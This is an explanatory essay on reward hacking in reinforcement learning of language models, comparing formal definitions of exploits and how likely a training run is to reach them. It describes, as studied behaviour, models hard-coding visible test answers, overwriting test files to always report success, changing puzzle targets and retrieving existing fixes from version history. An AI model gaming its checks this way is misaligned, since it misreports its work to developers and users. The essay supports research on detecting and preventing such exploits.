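# Reward exploits that exist and reward exploits a policy can reach

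## Reward exploits and the policies that find them

A reward exploit is a way of earning a high score in a training environment without doing the task the score is meant to measure. Exploits arise in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. They have appeared in video games, robotics and, more recently, the programming tasks on which companies train language models.

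A training environment consists of the tasks, the files and tools the system can reach, and the code that computes the reward. An exploit can exist in an environment without any system ever using it. Whether training rewards the exploit depends partly on how likely the system is to find it and how many chances it gets. So "this environment has exploits" can mean that some possible system could carry one out, or that the particular system in training probably will. An engineer deciding what to repair needs to know which meaning applies, and so does a buyer who hears that an environment has no exploits.

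### The training loop

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from weighted possibilities. Researchers call the model a *policy*, meaning a rule that gives each possible behaviour a probability in each situation. Given the same programming task ten times, the model will write ten somewhat different programs, and reinforcement learning makes the kinds that earn more reward more likely.

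*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a handbook based on the author's own training runs, describes one turn of the training loop. The policy is given a task, such as fixing a bug, and produces several complete attempts, called *rollouts*. A program called the reward function scores each rollout. The training code then compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the policy's weights to make the text of above-average rollouts more probable and the text of below-average ones less probable. The adjusted policy produces the next batch of rollouts.

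Suppose the policy makes eight attempts and two pass the tests. Those two score 1, the other six score 0, and the group average is 0.25. The update pushes the policy toward the two that passed. It would do the same if one of them had passed by a trick, because the score is the only measure of an attempt's quality that the update uses. The updated policy then generates the next batch, so a trick that succeeds once is slightly more likely to appear again.

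If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, none scores above the group's average and the model learns nothing from them. Verma describes a run that failed this way because the task was so far beyond the model that the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. According to the handbook, reinforcement learning amplifies what a model already does sometimes and cannot teach it from scratch. This applies to exploits as well as honest solutions, so training cannot amplify a trick that never appears in a rollout.

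That limit applies to a single training step, though, and a long run has many. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about surprising results in machine learning, relays David Silver's account of how DeepMind's Go programs found moves no human had considered. The programs made millions of small discoveries, each building on the play that earlier ones had produced. A behaviour with almost no chance of occurring at the start of a run can become likely by the end if a series of smaller changes leads to it and each change earns some reward.

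The total number of attempts, or rollouts, in a training run is its *rollout budget*. It can reach the millions, and a model that makes that many attempts will try some odd things. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports 16 rollouts per question, 32 questions per step and 10,400 steps for one of its reasoning models, or about 5.3 million rollouts. For programming questions, a compiler ran the model's answer against a fixed set of test cases. More recent runs allow much longer attempts. *CodeMidas* (2026) allows up to 500 turns per rollout, where a turn is one round of the model acting and seeing the result. It uses 32 rollouts on each of 5,545 coding tasks, so one pass through the tasks yields about 177,000 rollouts, each scored 0 or 1. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on an Nvidia model, gives a batch size of 8,192 with 16 rollouts per sample.

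### Proxy reward, true reward and the boat in the lagoon

The *proxy reward* is the score used in training. The *true reward* is how well the behaviour serves what the designers wanted, whether or not anything measures it. Designers settle for a proxy because the true reward is usually impractical to measure. An *exploit* is a behaviour that earns high proxy reward while failing the intended task, and using one is *reward hacking*.

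The standard example of a reward exploit comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described training a system to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people understand the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim. Their system found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

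Here the proxy reward is the game score and the true reward is something like success in the race. The exploit existed before any learning system played the game, because the lagoon and its returning targets were already there, and training produced a policy that used it.

Dharna and colleagues retell the episode and note that the boat would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been arranged slightly differently or there had been no lagoon. Reading the reward function alone is not enough to find the exploit. They divide reward hacking into two kinds: cases where the reward is at fault because the scoring rules allow behaviour that misses the goal, and cases where the environment is built too loosely, so a glitch or oversight lets the system get round the task. They concede that the line between them is fuzzy. Both kinds appear in the example below.

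### A running example with three exploits

In this example, the coding task is to write a function that takes a date and returns the day of the week. The policy works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, where it can read a file of ten visible tests. When a rollout ends, a checking function runs the tests, and the proxy reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The environment contains three exploits. **Their probabilities are invented** and are for a single rollout under the starting policy, before any reinforcement learning.

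| Exploit | What the rollout does | Probability per rollout (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| A | Hard-codes the answers to the ten visible tests, so that the function works for those dates and no others | 2 in 100 |
| B | Replaces the checking function with one that reports success whatever the program does | 1 in 100,000 |
| C | Follows a long chain of steps through a flaw, unknown to anyone, in the software around the task, and ends with a recorded pass | 1 in a trillion |

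All three exist from the first day. Anyone who typed the right commands into the sandbox would collect the reward by any of the three routes. An ordinary training run, on the other hand, will meet only some of them: in a million rollouts from the starting policy, A would come up about 20,000 times and B about ten times, while the odds against seeing C even once would be a million to one. (These counts hold the policy still, which training does not do.)

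A, B and C are all *existing exploits*, but this policy will very probably sample A and B and almost certainly never sample C. An exploit is *reachable* for a given policy if, under a given training recipe and number of rollouts, the policy has a non-negligible chance of sampling it and having it reinforced. The training recipe includes the starting policy, the tasks and their order, and settings such as the number of rollouts per task.

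Exploits A and B are ordinary behaviour in real systems, whatever their true frequencies. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small environment built around an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can rewrite both the file that states the puzzle and the file that tests the answer. It can overwrite the test to always return "true", which is almost exactly exploit B, or change the target to a number it knows how to reach. In a follow-up on standard programming problems, the researchers looked for solutions that copied values directly from the visible tests, which is exploit A.

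The puzzle is unusually useful for research because answers can be checked easily and exactly. Khalifa and colleagues could therefore hide the true reward from training and still compute it for every rollout. They counted a rollout as hacking if its proxy reward was 1 and its true reward was 0. They trained eight off-the-shelf language models with reinforcement learning in this environment. Two learned to exploit it, while the other six got better at the puzzle.

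All eight models had the same environment, so the difference must lie in the models and in what they happened to sample. The researchers then took the models that had not learned to hack and changed their starting policy by first training them to imitate about 15,600 worked solutions by another model, of which roughly 1.2 percent cheated. Several of these models then learned the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated in over 96 percent of its answers at the final evaluation, nearly always by tampering with the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack by reinforcement learning alone, cheated in about 60 percent of its answers, by moving the target and never by tampering with the test file.

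Both exploits were available to both models, but someone who watched only the 3B model would have missed the test-file trick, which the 7B model used almost exclusively. The final counts don't show whether the 3B model never sampled that trick or sampled it occasionally but came to favor the other exploit during training. All the models here are also small by current standards.

### Which exploits matter, and what "none found" can mean

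The example raises two questions, and they have different answers.

If training can only amplify what the policy samples, then exploit A is an urgent problem for training in the date task, B may take a while to appear, and C will very likely have no effect during this run. An engineer with a week for repairs should work on A and B. It is harder to say whether C can safely be ignored, because its one-in-a-trillion probability applies only to the starting policy, and the exploit still exists in the sandbox.

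The other question is what an environment's owner may claim after looking for exploits and finding none. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of how AI agents cheat on the systems that grade them, distinguishes two kinds of evidence. The conditions that make an exploit possible, such as a test file that the agent can overwrite, are present before any agent runs, and an inspector can look for them in the code. Only the records of a run show whether an attempt affected the score. Inspecting the code could in principle reveal C, but running a model many times and reading the results would not, and an owner who did only that could honestly report finding no exploits.

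Even a modest change in the tasks can overturn such a report. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test suite for language models that use tools, pairs standard tasks with variants that make the honest solution harder but leave the available exploits unchanged. Exploit rates rose on the harder variants for every model, including some that had not exploited the standard tasks at all. Their zero rate was a correct measurement of those models on the standard tasks, but it was not a property of the exploits.

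*Exploit-free* can therefore mean that an environment has no exploits at all (the absolute sense), or that it has none that a stated policy can reach with a stated recipe and budget (the relative sense). With the invented numbers, repairing A and B would make the date task exploit-free in the relative sense for an ordinary run, but not in the absolute sense, because C would remain.

### What makes a policy stronger

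The relative claim becomes less reliable if the next policy is stronger. A *stronger policy* here means one with more capability, more attempts, longer attempts or more tools. Strictly, the number of attempts is set by the training run and the tools are part of the environment, but an increase in any of the four can make an exploit reachable that wasn't before.

The simplest case is more attempts. Ten thousand rollouts would probably miss exploit B, while ten million would find it about a hundred times. *BenchShield* shows the effect of longer attempts. It reports reward hacking in 314 of 456 agent runs, with the median first attempt at an exploit coming 60 percent of the way through a run and the median first success at 76 percent. Stopping every run halfway would have prevented more than half of those first attempts.

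The effects of capability and tools are harder to separate. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports an audit by Cursor, a company that makes programming software. The audit examined how models solve SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software bugs that people have already fixed. In 63 percent of the cases that Opus 4.8 Max solved, it had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. Its score dropped sharply when the auditors sealed the project's version history and restricted internet access. Jain thinks smarter models are more resourceful at finding existing fixes. But a model also needs internet access or the version history to retrieve them, so a new tool can create an exploit as well as help a policy reach an existing one.

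Strength in this sense means the ability to reach exploits, and it does not determine how often a policy will cheat. In the puzzle experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, a 3-billion-parameter model began using an exploit with no encouragement other than the reward, while Llama 3.1-8B, more than twice its size, had an exploit rate close to zero even after imitating the contaminated solutions.

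## What it means for an exploit to exist

Exploit C counts as existing because some possible policy could carry it out. But "some possible policy" could cover every behaviour anyone can describe, or only the few policies that someone has compared. Anyone who defines reward hacking formally has to choose which policies count as possible, and researchers have made different choices.

### Two rewards that disagree about two policies

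Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they describe as the first formal definition. It uses expected reward, the average a policy would earn over very many rollouts. Write P(π) for the expected proxy reward of a policy π and T(π) for its expected true reward. In a given environment, the two reward functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

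P(π′) > P(π) and T(π′) < T(π).

Moving from π to π′ would raise the score but worsen the real outcome. If the set contains no such pair, the reward functions are *unhackable* relative to it. Both inequalities are strict, so a tie never counts as a disagreement.

The definition deliberately leaves out how training gets from one policy to another. Reinforcement learning is hard to predict and sometimes jumps to a new kind of behaviour, so Skalse and colleagues wanted a condition that would rule out hacking whatever route training took.

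We can apply the definition to three policies for the date task, again with invented numbers. The honest policy solves the task in 80 percent of rollouts. The lazy policy gives up sooner and solves it in 50 percent. The exploiting policy replaces the checking function in every rollout and never writes a working program.

| Policy | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.8 |
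| Lazy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exploiting | 1 | 0 |

Relative to the first two policies, the rewards are unhackable because the honest policy earns more of both rewards. Adding the third policy makes them hackable, because the exploiting policy earns 0.2 more proxy reward than the honest one and 0.8 less true reward. The only difference between the two cases is the added policy, since the sandbox, the tests and the checking function are the same.

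A policy that cheats only some of the time also has this effect. Suppose it uses the exploit in each rollout with probability e and otherwise behaves honestly. Its expected proxy reward is (1 − e) × 0.8 + e × 1, or 0.8 + 0.2e, and its expected true reward is 0.8 − 0.8e. For any e above zero, it gets more proxy reward and less true reward than the honest policy. At exploit B's starting rate of 1 in 100,000, it gets 0.000002 more proxy reward and 0.000008 less true reward. The definition sets no minimum size for these differences, so this policy and the honest one are enough to make the rewards hackable.

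### All policies, or only some of them

Skalse and colleagues give a simpler example in which changing the policy set changes whether an exploit exists. A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. The proxy reward is 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If each policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, there are eight policies, and none has a higher proxy reward than another but a lower value to the owner. This is because the proxy omits only the kitchen, and any difference in proxy reward is at least as large as the kitchen's value.

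The same two reward functions become hackable if the robot can randomize its actions. One policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, for a true reward of 1.5 and a proxy reward of 0.5. Another cleans only the attic and earns 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

A *stochastic* policy may choose its actions at random, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two reward functions are unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies, then either one of them is constant, giving every policy the same expected reward, or the two rank all policies identically. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem includes both.) A proxy that ranks any of these policies differently from the true reward is therefore hackable, unless one of the two is constant. The result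 assumes finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

The proof uses the fact that expected reward is linear in *visit counts*. A policy's visit count for a state and an action is how often, on average, the policy takes that action in that state, with later steps discounted. The expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of each visit count times the corresponding reward. If a policy tosses a coin to choose between two other policies, its visit counts are the average of theirs, and so is its expected reward, under any reward function.

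The easiest version of the argument allows policies that toss such a coin once and remember the result:

1. Suppose two reward functions are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
2. Mix the best and the worst in every proportion. Both expected rewards rise steadily as the share of the best policy grows.
3. Take any other policy. Find the mixture that equals it in proxy reward, and the mixture that equals it in true reward.
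4. If those are different mixtures, one halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses to it on the other. That would make the rewards hackable, so they must be the same mixture.
5. Since this holds for every policy, the two reward functions put all policies in the same order.

The full theorem covers *stationary* policies, whose choices depend only on the current state and so can't depend on an earlier coin flip. In a hallway, picking left or right once and sticking with it is different from picking afresh at every step. The proof therefore works with the visit counts directly. It requires the policy set to contain an *open set*, roughly a policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. The visit counts of those policies fill a small region of space. At any point in the region, each reward function has a flat boundary between better and worse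 neighbours. Unless the two boundaries coincide and have the same better side, some neighbour is better on one reward and worse on the other. If they do, the two rewards agree on the whole policy set, because expected reward is linear in the visit counts.

Skalse and colleagues show that ignoring incompetent policies, which training should move away from, does not rule out exploits. The set of all policies within any fixed margin of the best score still contains an open set, as does the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state.

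The theorem may not apply to neural networks. A language model has far fewer weights than there are possible input texts, so the policies it can represent are a small subset of all policies and need not contain an open set. The theorem doesn't cover infinite sets that contain no open set, and Skalse and colleagues construct one that allows an unhackable pair and one that doesn't. This hardly matters for the date task, where the honest and exploiting policies are enough to establish hackability without the theorem.

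With a finite set of policies, the result is nearly the reverse. Skalse and colleagues argue that for any true reward, there is another reward function that is unhackable with respect to it, is not constant, and ranks the policies differently. To prove this, they gradually deform the true reward into its negative and stop at the first point where a strict preference between two policies becomes a tie, which changes the ranking before any preference has reversed. The original statement requires only that at least two policies in the set have different visit counts.

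That condition turned out to be slightly too weak. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the requirement that the visit counts must not all lie on a single line. For example, the visit counts of an honest policy, an exploiting policy and an even mixture of the two lie on a line. Under any reward function the mixture earns the average of the other two, so a tie between any two of the three makes all three equal. Every reward function therefore ranks them in the original order, in the reverse order or all equal, so no proxy can be different but safe. Any set of two policies has the same limitation, since two points always lie on a line.

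Even the corrected theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists. The proxy an engineer actually uses may not be safe. In the three-policy example, the policy set is finite, but the rewards are still hackable.

### Comparing with a reference policy

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict", and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan agree in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). Laidlaw and colleagues also think a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from functions that nobody would use as a proxy. For example, optimizing the true reward with its sign flipped lowers the true reward, but it is odd to call that reward hacking.

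One definition of reward hacking starts from a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behaviour. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The proxy is *hackable* if some policy with the highest possible proxy reward earns less true reward than the base policy.

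One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true reward is based on total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under normal driving. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on average speed alone, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,280 for the base policy to about −57,380. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so data from normal driving contain almost no evidence against the proxy.

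The definition therefore allows proxy and true reward to differ by any amount in places where the base policy rarely or never goes. This fits how people write reward functions, which is with typical behaviour in mind. It also leads Laidlaw and colleagues to penalize policies for moving too far from the base policy. But whether a policy counts as reward hacking now depends on the choice of base policy. In the three-policy example, if the base policy is the honest one, any amount of learned exploiting is reward hacking. If it is the lazy one, the threshold is the lazy policy's true reward of 0.5, and the mixed policy stays above that until e reaches 0.375. A policy that cheats in a third of its rollouts would therefore not count as reward hacking.

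A stronger guarantee is possible when the trained policy is compared only with a reference policy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a flawed, human-written reward function and correct it in rounds. In each round they train a policy on the current reward, compare its rollouts with those of the reference policy, and fit a correction to judgments about which rollouts are better. They prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

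The repaired reward and the true reward are therefore unhackable relative to the set containing only the trained policy and the reference policy. The trained policy maximizes the repaired reward, so the reference can't score higher on it, and by the theorem the reference can't score higher on the true reward either. The set contains no other pair to check.

The proof assumes error-free judgments, a comparison of every possible pair of rollouts from the two policies, and training that finds an exactly optimal policy. The experiments used simulated, noisy judgments, so the guarantee describes an idealized version of the method. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained for longer on the repaired rewards, results in the traffic and pandemic simulators held steady or improved, but those in a simulator of insulin treatment for diabetes eventually got worse. The longer run had produced a third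 policy, which the two-policy guarantee doesn't cover.

### When the simulator is wrong instead of the score

A policy can benefit from errors in the environment as well as errors in the reward, particularly if the environment is a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what happens after each action. Behaviour that works well in the simulator may then fail in reality.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adapts the definition of Skalse and colleagues to cases where the reward is fixed but the rules for what happens next differ, such as between a simulator and reality. Two sets of rules are *exploitable* relative to a set of policies if one policy in the set has a higher expected reward than another under the first set of rules and a lower one under the second. If the policy set contains an open set, any two sets of rules are exploitable unless they put all the policies in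 the same order or every policy has the same expected reward under one of them.

The earlier proof doesn't work here because expected reward is not linear in the probabilities of what happens next. The new proof uses the slope of expected reward as a policy changes. If some small adjustment to a policy raises its expected reward under one set of rules and lowers it under the other, then a small step in that direction and a small step in the opposite direction give two policies that the two sets of rules rank in opposite orders. If no policy in the open set allows such an adjustment, the two sets of rules must rank all policies alike. The same argument proves the theorem about reward functions.

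For finite policy sets, the paper finds no matching guarantee that a different but safe simulator exists. In the counterexample, one policy always earns the reward, one never does, and a third falls in between, whatever happens next. Every simulator therefore ranks the three in the same order. The guarantee fails there only because no simulator is different, and none is exploitable either.

The paper also has a more forgiving definition, which ignores disagreements unless the gap exceeds some tolerance ε under both sets of rules. This gives a *safe horizon*. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no disagreement larger than ε can occur if the effective number of steps a policy plans over is at most

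H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2,

where δ is the largest error in the simulator's predictions for any single step, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a tolerance of 1 and a largest error of 0.01, H is 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.0001 extends it to 101.

Unusually, this guarantee holds for every set of policies. The drawback is that δ measures the worst error anywhere, including places that no policy in training visits. Exploit C is a flaw in the software around the date task, so one can compare the sandbox with a corrected version. The two may behave completely differently at the flawed step, which makes δ equal to 1 and H equal to 1 + ε. If the tolerance ε is below 1, H is less than two steps, which is too short for almost any programming task. The flaw has this effect even if a policy would need a trillion rollouts to reach it.

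### Does exploit C count?

All these definitions compare policies without specifying how training would reach them. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) comes closer to the training process by defining reward hacking for a single update, which qualifies if it raises expected proxy reward and lowers expected true reward. This is the condition of Skalse and colleagues applied to the policies before and after the update.

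A definition of reward hacking that requires true reward to fall as proxy reward rises can miss an exploit that is becoming more common. Suppose an update raises a policy's success rate in honest rollouts from 0.8 to 0.9 but also makes it exploit the reward in 5 percent of all rollouts. Expected proxy reward rises to 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05, or 0.905. Expected true reward also rises, to 0.855, so the definition does not count the update as reward hacking.

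Suppose an engineer has repaired exploits A and B in the date task and only C is left. Whether the environment still has an exploit depends on whose definition the engineer uses.

| Definition | Policies under comparison | Does C count? |
|---|---|---|
| Skalse and colleagues, all stochastic policies | Every possible pair | Yes. The set includes a policy that carries out C every time |
| Skalse and colleagues, a finite list | Every pair on the list | Only if a policy on the list uses C enough to reverse a ranking |
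| Laidlaw and colleagues, hackable proxy | The base policy and any policy with the highest possible proxy reward | Yes, for any base policy with some true reward to lose |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, hacking in a given run | The base policy and the trained policy | Almost certainly not in an ordinary run |
| Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues | The reference policy and the best policy under the repaired reward | Only if that best policy uses C |
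| *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, all stochastic policies | Every possible pair, in the sandbox and in a corrected copy | Yes |
| Opryshko and colleagues | The policies before and after one update | Only if the update makes C common enough to lower true reward |

The third row holds even if an honest policy could pass the tests every time. A policy that always used C would also get a proxy reward of 1, and under that definition a proxy is hackable if *any* top-scoring policy falls below the base policy.

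People could fill in this table differently and still agree about the sandbox. C is a fact about the software, and each "yes" comes from comparing policies that include one that would use C. An exploit therefore exists relative to a set of policies, and the dispute is over which set to use. The set of all policies makes sense for someone who must vouch for the environment whatever policy runs in it, and C then counts as an exploit. That set is far too large for someone about to start one training run, who needs the set of policies that training is likely to sample. The smaller sets in the table don't fit either, because someone has to name their members in advance or wait for training to produce them.

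An exploit can exist in an environment even if some policies almost never reach it. Opryshko and colleagues built a test environment for a simulated robot arm with a hidden button that added a one-time bonus of 50 to the reward after the arm had spent 15 consecutive frames in a small region. Random movement was so unlikely to trigger the button that the researchers could treat data from a random policy as free of hacking. A policy trained in the same environment with a standard learning algorithm learned to exploit the bonus.

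Skalse and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own definition, writing that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their example is a dishwashing agent that might in principle solve climate change. This behaviour would have low proxy reward and enormous true reward, which makes the two rewards hackable, but training would never find it. They suggest that future work measure hackability in proportion to the probability of meeting a given sequence of policies while optimizing the proxy. For the date task, that would mean replacing the "yes" beside exploit C with an estimate of how likely a particular run is to reach it.

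## When an exploit is likely enough to be sampled

We can't say how likely a training run is to reach exploit C until we define "reach". People use the word in at least four senses, and an exploit can be within reach in one sense but far out of reach in another.

The weakest sense is that the policy gives the behaviour a probability above zero. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary some probability at every step. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, point out that every finite text the generation rules permit therefore has some chance of appearing. By that standard the policy in the date task can reach A, B and C, and it can also write a flawless proof of any theorem whose proof fits in its output. (Sampling settings can create exceptions. Researchers often discard the least likely tokens at each step, which gives some texts a probability of exactly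 zero.)

It is more useful to call an exploit reachable if the initial policy would probably produce it at least once within the rollout budget. In a run of a million rollouts, A and B meet this condition but C does not.

A behaviour that is too unlikely to be sampled at first may become likely enough later, because training first reinforces other behaviours that lead toward it. DeepMind's Go programs developed their unfamiliar moves this way.

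A small change to the prompt or weights may make an unlikely behaviour likely. Some of Khalifa and colleagues' models began cheating only after imitating a set of solutions, about 1 percent of which were cheats. A prompt that names the file containing the checking function might make exploit B likely too.

The definition of a reachable exploit so far includes any exploit that appears within the budget, whether or not training first had to make it more likely. It excludes exploits that need a different prompt or different starting weights, because changing either would give a different policy with its own reachable exploits.

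### The chance of at least one appearance

Suppose each rollout uses an exploit with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that N rollouts all miss it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

The table applies this to three budgets. The middle one is roughly what *DeepSeek-R1* reports, and the others represent a small experiment and a larger run.

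| Probability per rollout | 12,800 rollouts | 5.3 million rollouts | 19.3 million rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 (exploit A) | Near certain | Near certain | Near certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 72% | Near certain | Near certain |
| 1 in 100,000 (exploit B) | 12% | Near certain | Near certain |
| 1 in a million | 1.3% | 99.5% | Near certain |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 1 in a trillion (exploit C) | 1 in 78 million | 1 in 190,000 | 1 in 52,000 |

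When Np, the expected number of appearances, is far below 1, it nearly equals the chance of seeing the exploit at least once. That chance is 63 percent when Np is 1 and 95 percent when Np is 3. A run would need about 690 billion rollouts for an even chance of seeing C.

N should include only the rollouts in which the exploit could work. If an exploit depends on a bug in one task's tests, a pass through the tasks in *CodeMidas* gives the policy only 32 chances to find it, and at p = 1 in 1,000 the policy has about a 3 percent chance of finding it at least once. An exploit with the same p that works on all 5,545 tasks would turn up about 177 times. Exploits like B therefore have more chances to be sampled than honest solutions to hard problems, because a correct solution usually works on only one problem, while replacing the checking function works on every task that shares the sandbox.

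The formula also assumes that p is constant. During training, p can rise quickly once the exploit has earned reward, but it can also fall. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that rare correct solutions may disappear from a model before training samples and reinforces them often enough. The same should be true of rare exploits. If a run hasn't sampled B in a hundred steps, its chance of sampling B in the next hundred may be lower than the table implies.

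### Coverage

In reinforcement learning theory, *coverage* is roughly how much probability a policy gives to the responses that would earn high reward. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) measures it with a number C_base, which is smaller for a model that produces the best response more often. The number of responses one must draw from the starting model to include the best one with probability at least 1 − ε is proportional to C_base/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. *TailSFT* (2026) makes this link between coverage and sampling budget explicit with a *coverage profile*, which describes the useful responses that about N samples would turn up.

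Although this literature is about good answers, its theorems depend on which responses earn reward, so they also apply to exploits, which earn reward by definition. A starting policy can cover an exploit well and the honest solution poorly, which gives training much more opportunity to learn the exploit.

How much coverage limits training is harder to establish. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the final outcome earns reward, any training method may, in the worst case, have to check exponentially many responses before it improves much on the starting model. Ordinary training problems may be easier. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work by Foster and colleagues that found good coverage necessary in many cases, but not all.

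Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by controlling the starting probability. The task was to produce a particular film quotation, and the reward was all or nothing, apart from a penalty for length. They measured how often each model produced the quotation before and after reinforcement learning, using 10,000 samples each time.

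| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, first fine-tuned on the quotation | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The two Qwen3-8B rows are the cleanest comparison because only the fine-tuning differs between them. The same model went from never learning the behaviour to always producing it. The other rows differ in both starting probability and model.

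Clay and colleagues attribute the failures to the difficulty of producing the quotation by chance. This explanation fits the last row well but Qwen2-1.5B less well, since at 0.31 percent the quotation should appear about ten times in a few thousand rollouts. Sampling a behaviour may not be enough to get it reinforced.

### Does training only sharpen what is already there?

If the starting policy's samples limit what training can produce, an engineer could list the reachable exploits by sampling that policy heavily before training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that such a limit exists, and the claim has been in dispute since.

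Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percent ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

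A model given many attempts could reach a correct answer by guessing, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The starting model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The researchers concluded that training makes a model find solutions more efficiently but does not give it new ones.

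The main evidence on the other side came from ProRL, a recipe for unusually long reinforcement learning runs. Its developers reported that it extended a model's abilities on tasks where the starting model did badly. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, then compared each ProRL model with its starting model question by question, giving both the same number of attempts, between 1,024 and 16,384 per question depending on the benchmark. A later ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved at least once. Each of the seven other trained models in their main comparison also lost more questions than it gained, though in a separate experiment training produced a net gain on two of six benchmarks.

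This result partly supports both sides. On three families of puzzles, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts shown. On a puzzle about counting legs, it solved 28 percent of questions on the first attempt, compared with 4 percent for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts, however, the starting model solved 40 percent and the ProRL model solved 30 percent.

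Even the 48 gains are ambiguous, because a finite number of failed attempts can't show that success was impossible. If a model can solve a question once in 10,000 tries, it will fail all of 8,192 attempts about 44 percent of the time. The numbers of attempts in this dispute are large for an evaluation, but a training run may give a trick that works on every task millions of chances. The finding that training stays within what a model does in a thousand samples would, if correct, still leave exploit B off the list.

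Training that is "only sharpening" can still make exploits much more common. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL raised the share of questions answered correctly at the first attempt from 12 percent to 96 percent, while the models before and after training both reached 100 percent given 2,048 attempts. By the standards of the dispute, the model learned nothing new on this task, but a similar rise in the use of exploit A would ruin the date task.

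In theory, sharpening gives some protection against very rare exploits. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as a shift of probability among solution strategies. In the idealized version, with unlimited sampling, training multiplies each strategy's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Strategies with equal reward therefore keep their original proportions. In the date task, A and C both earn a reward of 1, so C would remain 20 billion times rarer than A however long training continued. These proportions need not hold in a real run, because samples are limited and learning one behaviour alters others in the neural network.

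Several experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can often teach a model to combine skills it already has, even if it was never taught the combination. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues, who first taught models individual functions such as f and g but never the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then helped the models learn the combination. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used the same reinforcement learning data to train two models, one that had learned the component skills and one that had memorized finished combinations. With k attempts per problem, the first model stayed behind its trained version as k rose to 512, while the second matched its trained version by k = 32.

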